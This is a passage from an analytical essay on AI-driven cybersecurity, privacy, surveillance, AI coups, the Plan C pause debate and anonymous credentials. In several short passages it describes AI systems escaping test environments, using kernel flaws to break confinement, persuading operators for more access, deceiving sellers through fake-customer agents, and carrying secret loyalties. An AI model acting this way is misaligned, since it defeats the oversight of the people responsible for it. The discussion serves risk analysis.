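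Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That can still matter a great deal, because a maintainer who has time to check ten reports a week will learn about nine flaws in one week if nine of the ten are real, but will need nine weeks if only one is.

### Finding is now faster than fixing

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for each stage between finding a flaw and repairing it.

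| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, known to be patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Only 14% of the 530 had a known patch. Anthropic says that the usual 90-day period for repairs had only just begun and that it may have missed some patches. But it also says that maintainers are overloaded, partly by worthless AI-written reports from other people, and that some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

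Companies that repair their own code have been much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's commercial security tool used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had staff for the job and didn't have to negotiate with outside volunteers who maintain the code in their spare time.

AI can write patches for open-source projects too. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws planted in open-source code and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Someone still has to check whether a patch is correct and whether it breaks anything for existing users.

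A published patch then has to reach those users. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems update every 30 days, an eighth are still exposed after 90 days, or 125,000 out of a million. In practice, browsers mostly update themselves within days, while hospital equipment and factory controllers may run old software for years.

Better exploitation does the most harm after a patch is published, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it repaired. If they need 60 days to build a working attack, the average system in this example spends about 11 days exposed to it. If AI lets them build it on the first day, the average rises to about 43 days. To bring it back to 11, users would have to update four times as fast, halving the number of unpatched systems every seven and a half days. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploitation and an uncertain one in discovery. The uncertainty about discovery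 is not very comforting, because attackers can learn about a vulnerability from its published fix.

### Preventing flaws instead of patching them

Engineers can also rule out whole categories of flaw in advance. Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it, so the Heartbleed request would have produced an error instead of a leak. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages, and the share of Android's security flaws that involved memory fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Changing the language of new code had this effect even though most of the old code stayed in place, because old code tends to get safer as people find and fix its flaws.

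But a memory-safe program can still accept a forged certificate. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Ruling out errors of every kind requires formal verification.

A program has to average two whole numbers between 0 and 255, rounding down. It stores each number in a slot that holds at most 255, and larger results start again from 0.

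1. The programmer writes the specification, which is that for all a and b in this range with a no larger than b, the result must be (a + b) / 2, rounded down.
2. She first writes a program that adds the numbers and halves the sum. For 10 and 20 it correctly gives 15. For 100 and 200, the sum of 300 becomes 44, and the program gives 22.
3. She tries to prove that the program meets the specification. The proof checker requires a reason why a + b never exceeds 255. There isn't one, so she can't finish the proof, even if every test she ran used small numbers.
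4. She changes the program to compute a plus half of (b − a), rounding the half down. The difference always fits in the slot, and the result is never larger than b. Now the proof goes through, and for 100 and 200 the program gives 150.

A computer could test all the pairs here. Real programs use 64-bit numbers, which form 2¹²⁸ pairs. That is too many to test, so only a proof can cover them all.

Computers have been able to check such proofs for almost 60 years, but writing them was so laborious that few people did. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with under 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Hirai (2026) says in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* that formal verification is cheaper than ever because AI agents now write the proofs. In the Lean language, a simple, predictable program checks every step of a proof, so the user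 doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

In *Vitalik*, an essay on formal verification, Buterin (2026) describes how an AI could write a very fast program in low-level code that hardly anyone can read, together with a proof that it behaves exactly like a slow, readable version. People would inspect the readable version and run the fast one. He thinks verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. A STARK, for instance, is a complicated kind of cryptographic proof, but its main security property is simply that if the check passes, either the underlying hash function is broken or the program produced the stated output.

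A flaw in the software that verifies AI developers' proofs could also let a developer make a false claim with a proof that looks valid to inspectors. Buterin has the same worry about zero-knowledge payment systems, because a thief who broke one could empty it without anyone seeing how or when.

He is frank about past failures. In 2011 researchers found that CompCert, a formally verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), could produce an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit slot, much the same error as in the averaging example. The proof didn't rule this out because its description of the processor omitted the size limit. The proof was still very useful, since the same researchers found no errors in the part of the compiler where every rival they tested had some. In November 2025 Filippo Valsorda reported that a partly verified cryptographic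 library produced different keys and signatures on different machines. The fault was in code that the proof didn't cover.

Most of the failures Buterin describes came from unverified parts or forgotten requirements. He admits that engineers could write ten versions of Ethereum's core program, prove them all equivalent, and then find the same fatal mistake in every one. Hirai recommends writing critical programs in languages that can be defined in a few pages, so that more people can check whether the proof applies to the real machine.

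### Do the flaws run out?

Buterin still expects AI to help developers find every flaw, so he considers powerful AI attackers a serious but temporary problem. He rejects both the proposal to stop publishing source code and the view that security now requires defenders to always buy more AI time than attackers.

He is probably right about secrecy. Glasswing's partners planned to use Mythos to test compiled programs without their source code, and attackers can do the same. The spending argument also looks weaker for shared software, because thousands of companies can split the cost of securing one library, though they may not do so.

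The hope of finding every flaw needs more scrutiny, because fixing almost all of them is much less valuable than fixing all of them. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one, which makes the attacker almost certain to find at least one. If defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw first, the attacker still has a 46% chance of finding one that remains. If defenders have a 99% chance, that figure falls to 6%. The improvement from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of nearly eight.

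This assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who search first gain much more, which is the reasoning behind restricted release. The advantage doesn't last long, though. On Epoch AI's trend, an ordinary leading model would have matched the April version of Mythos by about November, and the PHP case shows that people were finding critical flaws with another company's model by October. New code also brings new flaws, so the search never finishes while people keep changing the software.

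### When the algorithm is the weak point

The flaw in wolfSSL was a mistake in a program, and a patch removed it. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm affects every program that uses the algorithm, even if the program is correct. Formal verification doesn't help, because the proofs assume that the mathematical problem is hard. Buterin describes a theorem about Signal, the encrypted messaging app. It shows that anyone who could learn a conversation's key just by watching the initial exchange could also solve a problem related to the one that protects Alice's exponent. If AI has found a way to solve that problem, the theorem is still true but no longer shows that the key is safe. In 2023, Signal added a second layer of protection that relies on different mathematics.

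The National Security Agency didn't name the weakened systems in its December warning, which left experts arguing over how serious the problem was. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said no practical attack had emerged. A vague warning makes it hard for engineers to decide what to replace first. But the night Lorenc's team spent on PHP is a good reason to be vague, since naming the algorithm would show every capable attacker where to look.

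NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of the three, including the one for agreeing on secret keys, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker would have to find unusually short distances between points. The third is a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions.

AI may be weakening lattices as well. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reports his view that recent AI progress in multiplying integers and matrices has coincided with new attacks on lattices. He thinks complete breaks are unlikely, and that the extra complexity of a new algorithm may cancel its theoretical advantage. But some systems may need longer keys, which would make them slower. For example, if the best attack on a system took 2¹²⁸ steps, an attack a thousand times faster would still take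 about 2¹¹⁸, far too many for anyone to carry out. The designers could restore the lost safety margin with a longer key.

Switching to new algorithms is still urgent for data that must stay secret for a long time. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once someone breaks the algorithm, and no later update will protect the recording. Digital signatures are different because a forger has to attack while people still accept the old algorithm.

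### Who pays for it

Technology companies provide much of the money. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to the Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project, which Google and Microsoft started in 2022 with $5 million, and another $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. These donations totaled $4 million, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. Participants can use the credits to fix vulnerabilities as well as find them, but volunteers can't live on them. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their stated value, because it values them at its own prices.

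Governments pay for some of the maintenance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays developers to maintain basic open-source components, and had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects by late 2024. The Dutch foundation NLnet distributes European Union money in small grants. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems. That work is closer to AI safety than to maintaining old software libraries.

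Among AI safety funders, the Foresight Institute has asked for this work most directly. In one call, it sought proposals for tools that use AI to find flaws and formally verify critical systems. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme and Buterin's ether fund could also pay for such work.

Fixing the serious flaws that Mythos has found in open-source projects would cost roughly $30 million. At the rate so far, about 3,900 of the flaws it rated high or critical will turn out to be that serious. If each took one engineer two full weeks to fix, the repairs would take 150 person-years, at $200,000 per engineer per year. The cost could be much lower, because the two weeks include waiting time and AI can help. But the estimate leaves out less serious flaws and everything that later models find. The $30 million is more than seven times Anthropic's cash donations and less than a tenth of what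 Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 alone.

### From a hack to a catastrophe

The most obvious danger is an attack on infrastructure. Galois's *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into the water infrastructure of greater Monterrey, which serves more than five million people. Galois sells formal methods, so it has an interest in concluding that patching isn't enough. But an independent think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is worried too. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that governments should treat AI hacking as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

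Two serious cyberattacks give some reason for doubt, because neither came close to the kind of catastrophe that AI safety funders want to prevent. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread around the world and cost roughly $10 billion, but no mass deaths followed.

This record comes from human attackers, though, most of whom wanted money or had reason to fear retaliation. A misaligned AI might not be restrained by either. It could also attack many utilities at once, leaving too few engineers to respond to them all. Even so, a long power failure would more likely be part of a catastrophe than the whole of it.

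Two other dangers involve AI systems themselves. Thieves who copied a leading model's weights could remove its safeguards and use it for anything, including designing weapons. And a misaligned system might break out of its developers' computers and copy itself elsewhere. AI agents have already left test environments and entered other organizations' systems. The combination of Linux flaws that Mythos found would help an intruder or a confined AI, since it turns limited access to a machine into full control.

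More secure open-source software would only partly help against both. A thief can also bribe an employee, and an AI might persuade its operators to give it more access, so closing one route helps less when another is more likely to work, as in the earlier formula. Fixing flaws also does more to stop an ordinary computer worm, which reuses the same few flaws, than to stop an AI that can look for a new one on every machine it reaches. Large models need expensive processors, which limits where such an AI could run, but stolen computing time is easy to buy.

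AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their models. Anthropic has promised to scan every new open-source package it adopts, and its rivals would lose billions if someone stole their best models. A charity that pays for the same scans may just save these companies money. They have less reason to care about a library they don't use or a water utility that can't install updates. Selling AI models also gives them more reason to fund finding vulnerabilities than fixing them. Charities would therefore add more by paying maintainers' salaries and helping utilities update.

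Attackers will use whatever tools defenders have, and the security executive Lahav warns that AI currently helps offence more than defence. Publishing better scanners alone could therefore make the next few years worse. Verified software helps attackers much less, because a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw gives them nothing to exploit. A funder concerned mainly with catastrophe could start with the parts of the Linux kernel that keep programs apart and the software that isolates AI agents during tests. Securing PHP would affect many more websites but do less to keep a dangerous model confined.

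## Does stronger privacy reduce AI risk or add to it?

Stronger privacy makes it harder for a government or company to use AI to hold power permanently, but it can also hide people who want to use AI for mass killing. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether good defences can replace mass surveillance. Cryptography offers a partial compromise for narrow questions, such as whether a DNA order contains part of a known pathogen, but it helps much less with vague ones, such as whether someone is planning an attack.

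### Watching everyone becomes cheap

Rulers have never had enough people to watch everyone. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still couldn't listen to every conversation. In his 2023 essay, Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb about this limit, "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Distant rulers had little attention to spare and had to rely on local officials, so some freedom survived even in despotic empires.

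AI could end the shortage of human attention that limits mass surveillance. People speak very roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, a cheap model could read a transcript of everything 100 million people say for about $210,000 a day, or $77 million a year. Recording and transcribing it all would cost more, but most people already carry a phone with a microphone.

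Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He fears similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country. Some authoritarian governments already let protests go ahead, then identify the participants and quietly go after them. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and he thinks robot armies would remove that check.

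*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone might use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and AI could do their work. The report describes three dangers: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on, and a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself.

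Privacy tools would do little against any of these. Encrypted messages don't stop a robot army, and auditors need to see more of what AI companies do to find a secret loyalty. Privacy does help people warn each other about a plot, and it helps opponents organize if the plot succeeds. Helping opponents organize could matter a great deal. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average, or 1,000 years if surveillance cuts that chance to 0.1%.

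Buterin wants to spread technology as well as hide data. *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* summarizes his essay "Balance of Power", in which he argues that economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to limit large institutions. He proposes forcing the powerful to share technology and letting outsiders build products that work with a dominant service without needing its owner's permission.

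### Identifying anonymous authors

Many people who criticize powerful institutions online rely on a false name. In July 2026, AI-assisted analysis identified Buterin as an anonymous contributor to an Ethereum proposal. One success doesn't show how often such analysis works, and Buterin has published far more text under his own name than most people.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing names, handles and personal links but keeping details such as employers and interests. An AI agent then searched the web for each user. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times.

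The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile and took minutes to do what might take a human investigator hours. At that price, a government could investigate a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million.

The researchers also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine. It got two wrong and gave no name for the other 22. Nobody could fully verify these matches because the scientists' identities are not public.

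For larger groups, the team built a four-step system. First, a model extracts identifying details from each account's posts. Second, the system converts those details into lists of numbers so that it can quickly find similar profiles among thousands or millions. Third, a model assesses the best candidates and picks one. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in the match and gives no answer if that confidence is too low.

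The system matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, with the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right. An adapted version of an older method designed for structured data, such as film ratings, matched 0.1%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning step, without which the new system matched only 4.4%. Linking two halves of a person's activity across film forums on Reddit was much harder, and the system matched only 2.8%.

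These percentages probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link to their LinkedIn profiles may never have cared about anonymity, so their posts give more away. In the main tests, every account also had a true match among the candidates. For 1,000 such accounts, the system would get about 451 right and 5 wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 had a match and it still made 5 mistakes, it would be right about 45 times. A tenth of the people it named would then be wrongly identified, which should matter to a court but might not matter to a secret police force.

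Most privacy tools hide something other than the text that gives an author away.

| Tool | What it hides | What can still identify an author |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The content of private messages | Public posts, and often records of who contacted whom |
| Anonymity networks such as Tor | The author's internet address | The text itself |
| Anonymous credentials | The name behind a proof, for example of membership | Anything the holder then writes |
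| Differential privacy | One person's effect on a statistic | Posts, which people publish in full |
| Rewriting by an AI on the author's own device | Writing style | The facts in the post |
| A separate account for each subject | The connection between subjects | Details that recur in several accounts |

Rewriting would have done little against the web-searching agent, which worked from a summary of facts and didn't need the original wording. Separate accounts should help more, because each gives an investigator less information. Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective protection for supposedly anonymous datasets has been not to release them. They suspect that something similar applies to online posts, but withholding posts would remove the reason to visit a forum.

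This makes a compromise that Buterin once hoped for less likely. He cites the economist David Friedman's prediction that cameras would cover the physical world while cryptography kept the online world private. Even perfect encryption is not enough to protect someone who publishes her views under a false name. Cryptography can still protect a private conversation between two dissidents, provided the encryption lasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, have joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography.

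### If one person could kill millions

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for more monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nearly all have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials.

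Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what is strongly forbidden, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

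Ordinary policing would not be enough against a black ball of this kind. If one person in a million would use it, about 8,000 people worldwide would. If the police stop 99% of them, 80 attacks succeed. Even if the police stop 99.99%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 55%.

Bostrom therefore imagines a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears and that continuously uploads encrypted video and audio for AI to interpret. If the AI detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the recording. The system blurs intimate images and can hide faces until they're needed for an investigation. Bostrom doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that such a system could help create a tyranny. He claims only that if a black ball arrives, something this intrusive might be the only way to survive it.

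Buterin quotes the scenario in his 2025 essay and answers that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He points out that governments funded gain-of-function research, which may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus was airborne. The first example is weak evidence because nobody has established that the pandemic began in a laboratory. The second shows that central authorities can be badly wrong for years, but it provides little evidence about how well a monitoring system would catch murderers.

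The stronger reply, in his 2023 essay, is that defence reduces the need for surveillance. A more secure internet gives governments less reason to violate people's privacy to hunt down individual hackers, and faster vaccines give them less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. The same arithmetic supports this argument. If the police stop 99% of attacks and filters and vaccines stop 99% of the rest, only one in 10,000 succeeds, the same as if the police alone had stopped 99.99%.

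How much monitoring the world needs therefore depends on the weapon. Defences that strong are at least conceivable against an airborne virus, but not against a bomb that anyone could build at home. If such a bomb turned out to be physically possible, Bostrom's argument would be very hard to reject.

### When nobody can see what an AI is doing

Private computing creates a similar difficulty for people who oversee AI. AI companies find some misuse by examining what users ask their models, which they can't do if the requests are encrypted or the model runs on the user's own machine. A secure enclave that hides a customer's data from a cloud provider can also hide what the customer's AI is doing with it. A system that runs on many computers with different owners may have no single operator who can switch it off.

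This matters most to people who want the option of a global pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that humanity should be able to stop AI development whenever it decides to, which requires the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activity. Supporters of downloadable models reply that criminals will get them anyway and that everyone else can use them for defence. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter supporting downloadable models. It also reports that nobody openly leads the opposition.

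Privacy and oversight conflict less for the largest AI models, because training one takes a huge data centre, which inspectors can monitor without reading any customer's data. Overseeing models small enough to run almost anywhere requires monitoring ordinary people's computers, so the choice between privacy and oversight gets harder as small models become more capable.

### Revealing only what the purpose needs

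A sniffer dog at an airport detects explosives without anyone opening the bag or learning what else is inside. Andrew Trask, who founded OpenMined, and several colleagues called the general idea structured transparency in a 2020 paper. The aim is for each party to learn exactly what an agreed purpose requires. Many disputes about privacy overlook this option and assume that someone either sees the data or doesn't.

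Trask and his colleagues split this into five requirements. Input privacy lets people contribute data without showing it to others. Output privacy means the result doesn't reveal more than intended. Input and output verification let people check that the data are genuine and the computation was correct. Flow governance covers who can change the rules.

Screening DNA orders is a good example. Companies that make synthetic DNA need to know whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen. Their customers don't want an outside screening service to see their research, and the service doesn't want to publish a catalogue of dangerous sequences. To protect both secrets, the comparison between orders and dangerous sequences has to use a secret key that no single party holds. Simple hashes wouldn't protect either secret, because many sequences are public and anyone could hash them and compare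 the results.

SecureDNA, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025, uses a protocol of this kind. In a toy version, with arithmetic modulo 23 as in Alice's proof, the secret key is 5. It is split between two key holders, one with the number 2 and the other with 3, and neither knows the sum. A public hash function turns every short piece of DNA into a number. Two dangerous pieces have the hashes 3 and 16. Raising these hashes to the power 5 gives 13 and 6, and the service stores only those two fingerprints.

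1. The DNA company cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and hashes each one. One piece comes out as 3.
2. The company picks a secret random number, 4, and computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to both key holders. They learn nothing about the piece, because every hash they could be asked about gives 12 for some choice of secret number.
3. The first key holder returns 12² = 144, which leaves 6. The second returns 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3. The company multiplies the answers to get 18.
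4. The company removes its own secret number by raising 18 to the power 3, which works because 4 × 3 = 12 is 1 modulo 11. The result is 13, the same as 3⁵.
5. The company sends 13 to the screening service, which finds it on the list. The company holds the order and asks the customer to explain it.

A harmless piece with the hash 9 would end up as 8, which isn't on the list. The service wouldn't see the order, only that someone had asked about a piece with the fingerprint 8, and with numbers of realistic size it couldn't work backwards without the key. The company still knows what it is making, but it never sees the list.

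### Who writes the list

The protocol protects input privacy well, but it meets the other requirements only with measures outside the cryptography. A company with unlimited queries could test one sequence after another and rebuild the list from the answers, so to protect output privacy the service has to limit queries and identify who is making them. Verification fails if a company screens one order and makes another, so somebody has to inspect the company or build the check into its machines. The screening also can't cover companies that don't take part or dangers that nobody has recognized yet.

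If the service and both key holders collude, they can fingerprint any sequence and search for it among past queries. Adding key holders in different countries makes collusion less likely, but it also lets more people stop the system by refusing to answer, unless the designers require only some of the key holders to respond.

The hardest part is flow governance, because the public can't check a secret list, and the same mathematics would work just as well on a list of banned books. Apple ran into this problem in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos against a hidden list of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud storage. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could demand additions to the list, such as political images, and that users would never know. Apple planned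 to include only images supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries, but this didn't satisfy the critics, and Apple abandoned the system in 2022.

DNA screening is easier to defend. It applies only to people who order synthetic DNA, its list covers a small number of pathogens, and experts mostly agree on which ones belong there. Its operators could also publish a hash of the list every month so that auditors could detect secret changes, though someone would still have to hear customers' appeals.

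Structured transparency would be a much weaker safeguard for something like the freedom tag. There is no list to compare a conversation with, so an AI has to judge whether the conversation sounds like a plot. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting and the AI catches 99% of them, it finds 7,920. If it also flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 8 million innocent people. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, and officers would have to look into the lives of everyone flagged to find the plotters. That would not be a narrow exception to privacy, though hiding everyone else's data would still be valuable.

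It makes sense to start monitoring meant to prevent mass killing with the few materials and machines an attacker needs, which leaves most of people's lives unmonitored. This approach fails if an attacker needs nothing unusual, which is the case that worried Bostrom.

### The argument over Plan C

Surveillance can concentrate power, and so can letting a few AI companies get far ahead of everyone else. Some people in AI safety regard the second as the least bad option if nobody can stop the AI race. Buterin and Scott Alexander quarreled over this in November 2026.

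*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sorts the possible strategies into two. Plan A, Alexander's first choice, is a global pause, ideally for decades. Plan C is for a world that fails to get one. If the leading companies take alignment (making AI share human aims) seriously, they agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows, perhaps six months or two. They spend the time on alignment research and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. Because the pause comes late, they can do the research with AI that is almost superintelligent.

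In Alexander's Plan C, the leading companies impose a halt on themselves. He allows for the case where only one careful company is in front, and he calls the plan dangerous. EconoTimes instead describes the plan as a single company taking a decisive lead and halting its rivals worldwide.

SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is Alexander's name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop at once, their worried employees should resign, and countries should restrict AI, whatever anyone else does. He objects that this weakens Plan C and may add little to the chance of Plan A.

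To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening, and things go well 80% of the time with a pause and 40% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%, and two thirds of it comes from Plan C. If resignations raise the chance of a pause to 25%, a fall of less than three percentage points in Plan C's success rate, to about 37%, would cancel the benefit.

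Mowshowitz (2026), a severe critic of Alexander's argument, agrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that a global pause probably won't happen and that a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable versions of SURA would help even Plan C on balance, in which case there is no trade-off.

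Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander on economic grounds. Precautions such as closer monitoring during training require money and time, and a company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. He argues that if the leaders stopped, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker discloses that the AI company Mechanize sponsored the newsletter and states that his views are independent.

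Buterin criticizes the plan using an idea from Alexander's earlier writing, that good people should prefer weapons that work better for good causes than for bad ones. Logical debate is such a weapon because it is easier to argue well for something true, while violence works equally well for any cause. Buterin puts racing for a lead in the same class as violence. Any group that believes it is the good one can use the same reasoning to justify racing, and he thinks both sides in an average conflict may have good grounds for that belief.

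He also doubts that the careful companies would stay friendly. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects them to start treating one another's faster work or weaker safeguards as threats, and he expects the pressure to stay ahead to reward secrecy. He adds that the companies' plans for sharing the wealth focus on their own countries and give everyone else no enforceable claim.

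Buterin's worry changes the calculation above, because a world under the permanent control of a few companies is also a catastrophe. If a quarter of Plan C's apparent successes ended that way, its real success rate would be 30%, and the overall success rate would drop from 48% to 40%. Resignations that raised the chance of a pause to 25% could then lower Plan C's original 40% success rate by about 4.4 percentage points, instead of 2.7, before they made the overall outcome worse. So fear of concentrated power strengthens the case for SURA, but with these numbers it doesn't settle the question.

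Alexander replied on Twitter, and Pace (2026) quotes much of the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander repeats that he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among careful companies second. He denies that people who try to bargain and fail should then press the better side to surrender. For example, he hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

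In another of Pace's comparisons, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Pace puts the reader in charge of a government that can stop both groups, while in Alexander's examples nobody has power over both sides. If governments can stop every company, Plan C is unnecessary and Pace's comparison fits. If they can't, asking only the careful companies to stop looks like asking Ukraine to disarm. But a failed attempt at safe superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who built it, whereas Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to kill Ukrainians. Alexander's argument therefore works only if careful companies are substantially safer than their rivals, as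 well as better intentioned.

A pause that one company can reverse may also be a middle course. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a pause. Irving proposes that one company stop its work on more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company followed. The company would lose some of its lead but wouldn't have to leave the race permanently. Irving also disputes that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do, because each company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

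Buterin's proposals aim to prevent anyone from having sole control of the leading AI system. Besides spreading defensive AI widely, he suggests a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights between several jurisdictions, each of which could stop the model by switching off its part. This would make the model slow. If the weights were spread over three countries with a 100-millisecond delay between each, each token would take at least 0.3 seconds, and a 1,000-token answer at least five minutes. That could be acceptable for closely supervised research, but a company trying to keep a two-month lead would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

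## What does decentralized identity offer against AI impersonation?

The anonymity that protects a dissident also lets one operator pose as thousands of people. Decentralized identity could limit this without making anyone give a name, because a website can check that each account belongs to a different person without learning who that person is. It would work best against crude, large-scale impersonation. A very capable AI could persuade people without fake accounts, or pay real people for their accounts. The strongest argument that these tools could protect against catastrophe is that they could link AI agents to people who are accountable for them.

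### Accounts without people

In 2017 the US communications regulator asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and bots generated nearly 18 million of the comments it received. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) cite the case in *Personhood credentials* and note that the methods were far cruder than today's. They expect the problem to get worse because AI accounts are getting cheaper and harder to tell from people. At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could write 18 million different comments of 200 tokens each for about $360.

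The usual defences against fake accounts are becoming less effective. AI can solve the puzzles websites use to block bots, and it can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence. Phone numbers and email addresses are easy to get in bulk. Paid subscriptions exclude people who can't afford them, but not criminals who profit from fake accounts. Thousands of fake accounts can also make a fringe opinion look popular just by reposting what real people wrote, and detecting AI-written text doesn't help against this.

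An AI agent can also deceive people by admitting that it is an AI but claiming to work for a customer who doesn't exist. For example, one buyer on an auction site could have ten such agents make very low offers, so that the seller loses confidence and accepts a slightly better offer from an eleventh, not knowing that all eleven have the same owner.

### One person with two accounts

An anonymous credential, an idea from the 1980s, lets its holder prove one fact about herself without revealing anything else. Here the fact is that she is a person the issuer has not enrolled before. Alice can reuse her secret exponent, 7, and her public key, 13, with arithmetic modulo 23.

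1. Enrol. Alice shows the issuer her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport, marks its number as used and signs her public key. It never sees the 7.
2. Join a forum. A public hash function turns the forum's name into a number, 3. Alice raises it to her secret power and gets 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2. She sends the forum this code, with a zero-knowledge proof that the exponent behind it also belongs to a key the issuer signed. The proof doesn't reveal which key.
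3. Try again. The forum has no account with the code 2, so it opens one. If Alice registers a second time, or comes back after a ban, she can only produce 2 again.
4. Join a marketplace. Its name hashes to 8, and 8⁷ leaves 12, so Alice's code there is 12.

If the two sites compare records, they find a 2 and a 12, with nothing to connect them. An issuer that remembers whose key is 13 can't connect them either, because computing the codes requires the 7. Cryptographers call such a code a nullifier. A forum that wants to allow three accounts per person can hash its own name with 1, 2 or 3, which gives each person three codes that the forum can't link.

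*Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025) describes designs in which the code is a hash of the secret and the service's name, with no exponents. This difference has mattered more since the National Security Agency's December warning. With exponents, anyone who learned to work back from 13 to 7 could compute Alice's code for every site and link accounts she had opened years ago. A hash would still hide her secret, although forgers might be able to fake the accompanying proof if that proof relied on the weakened mathematics.

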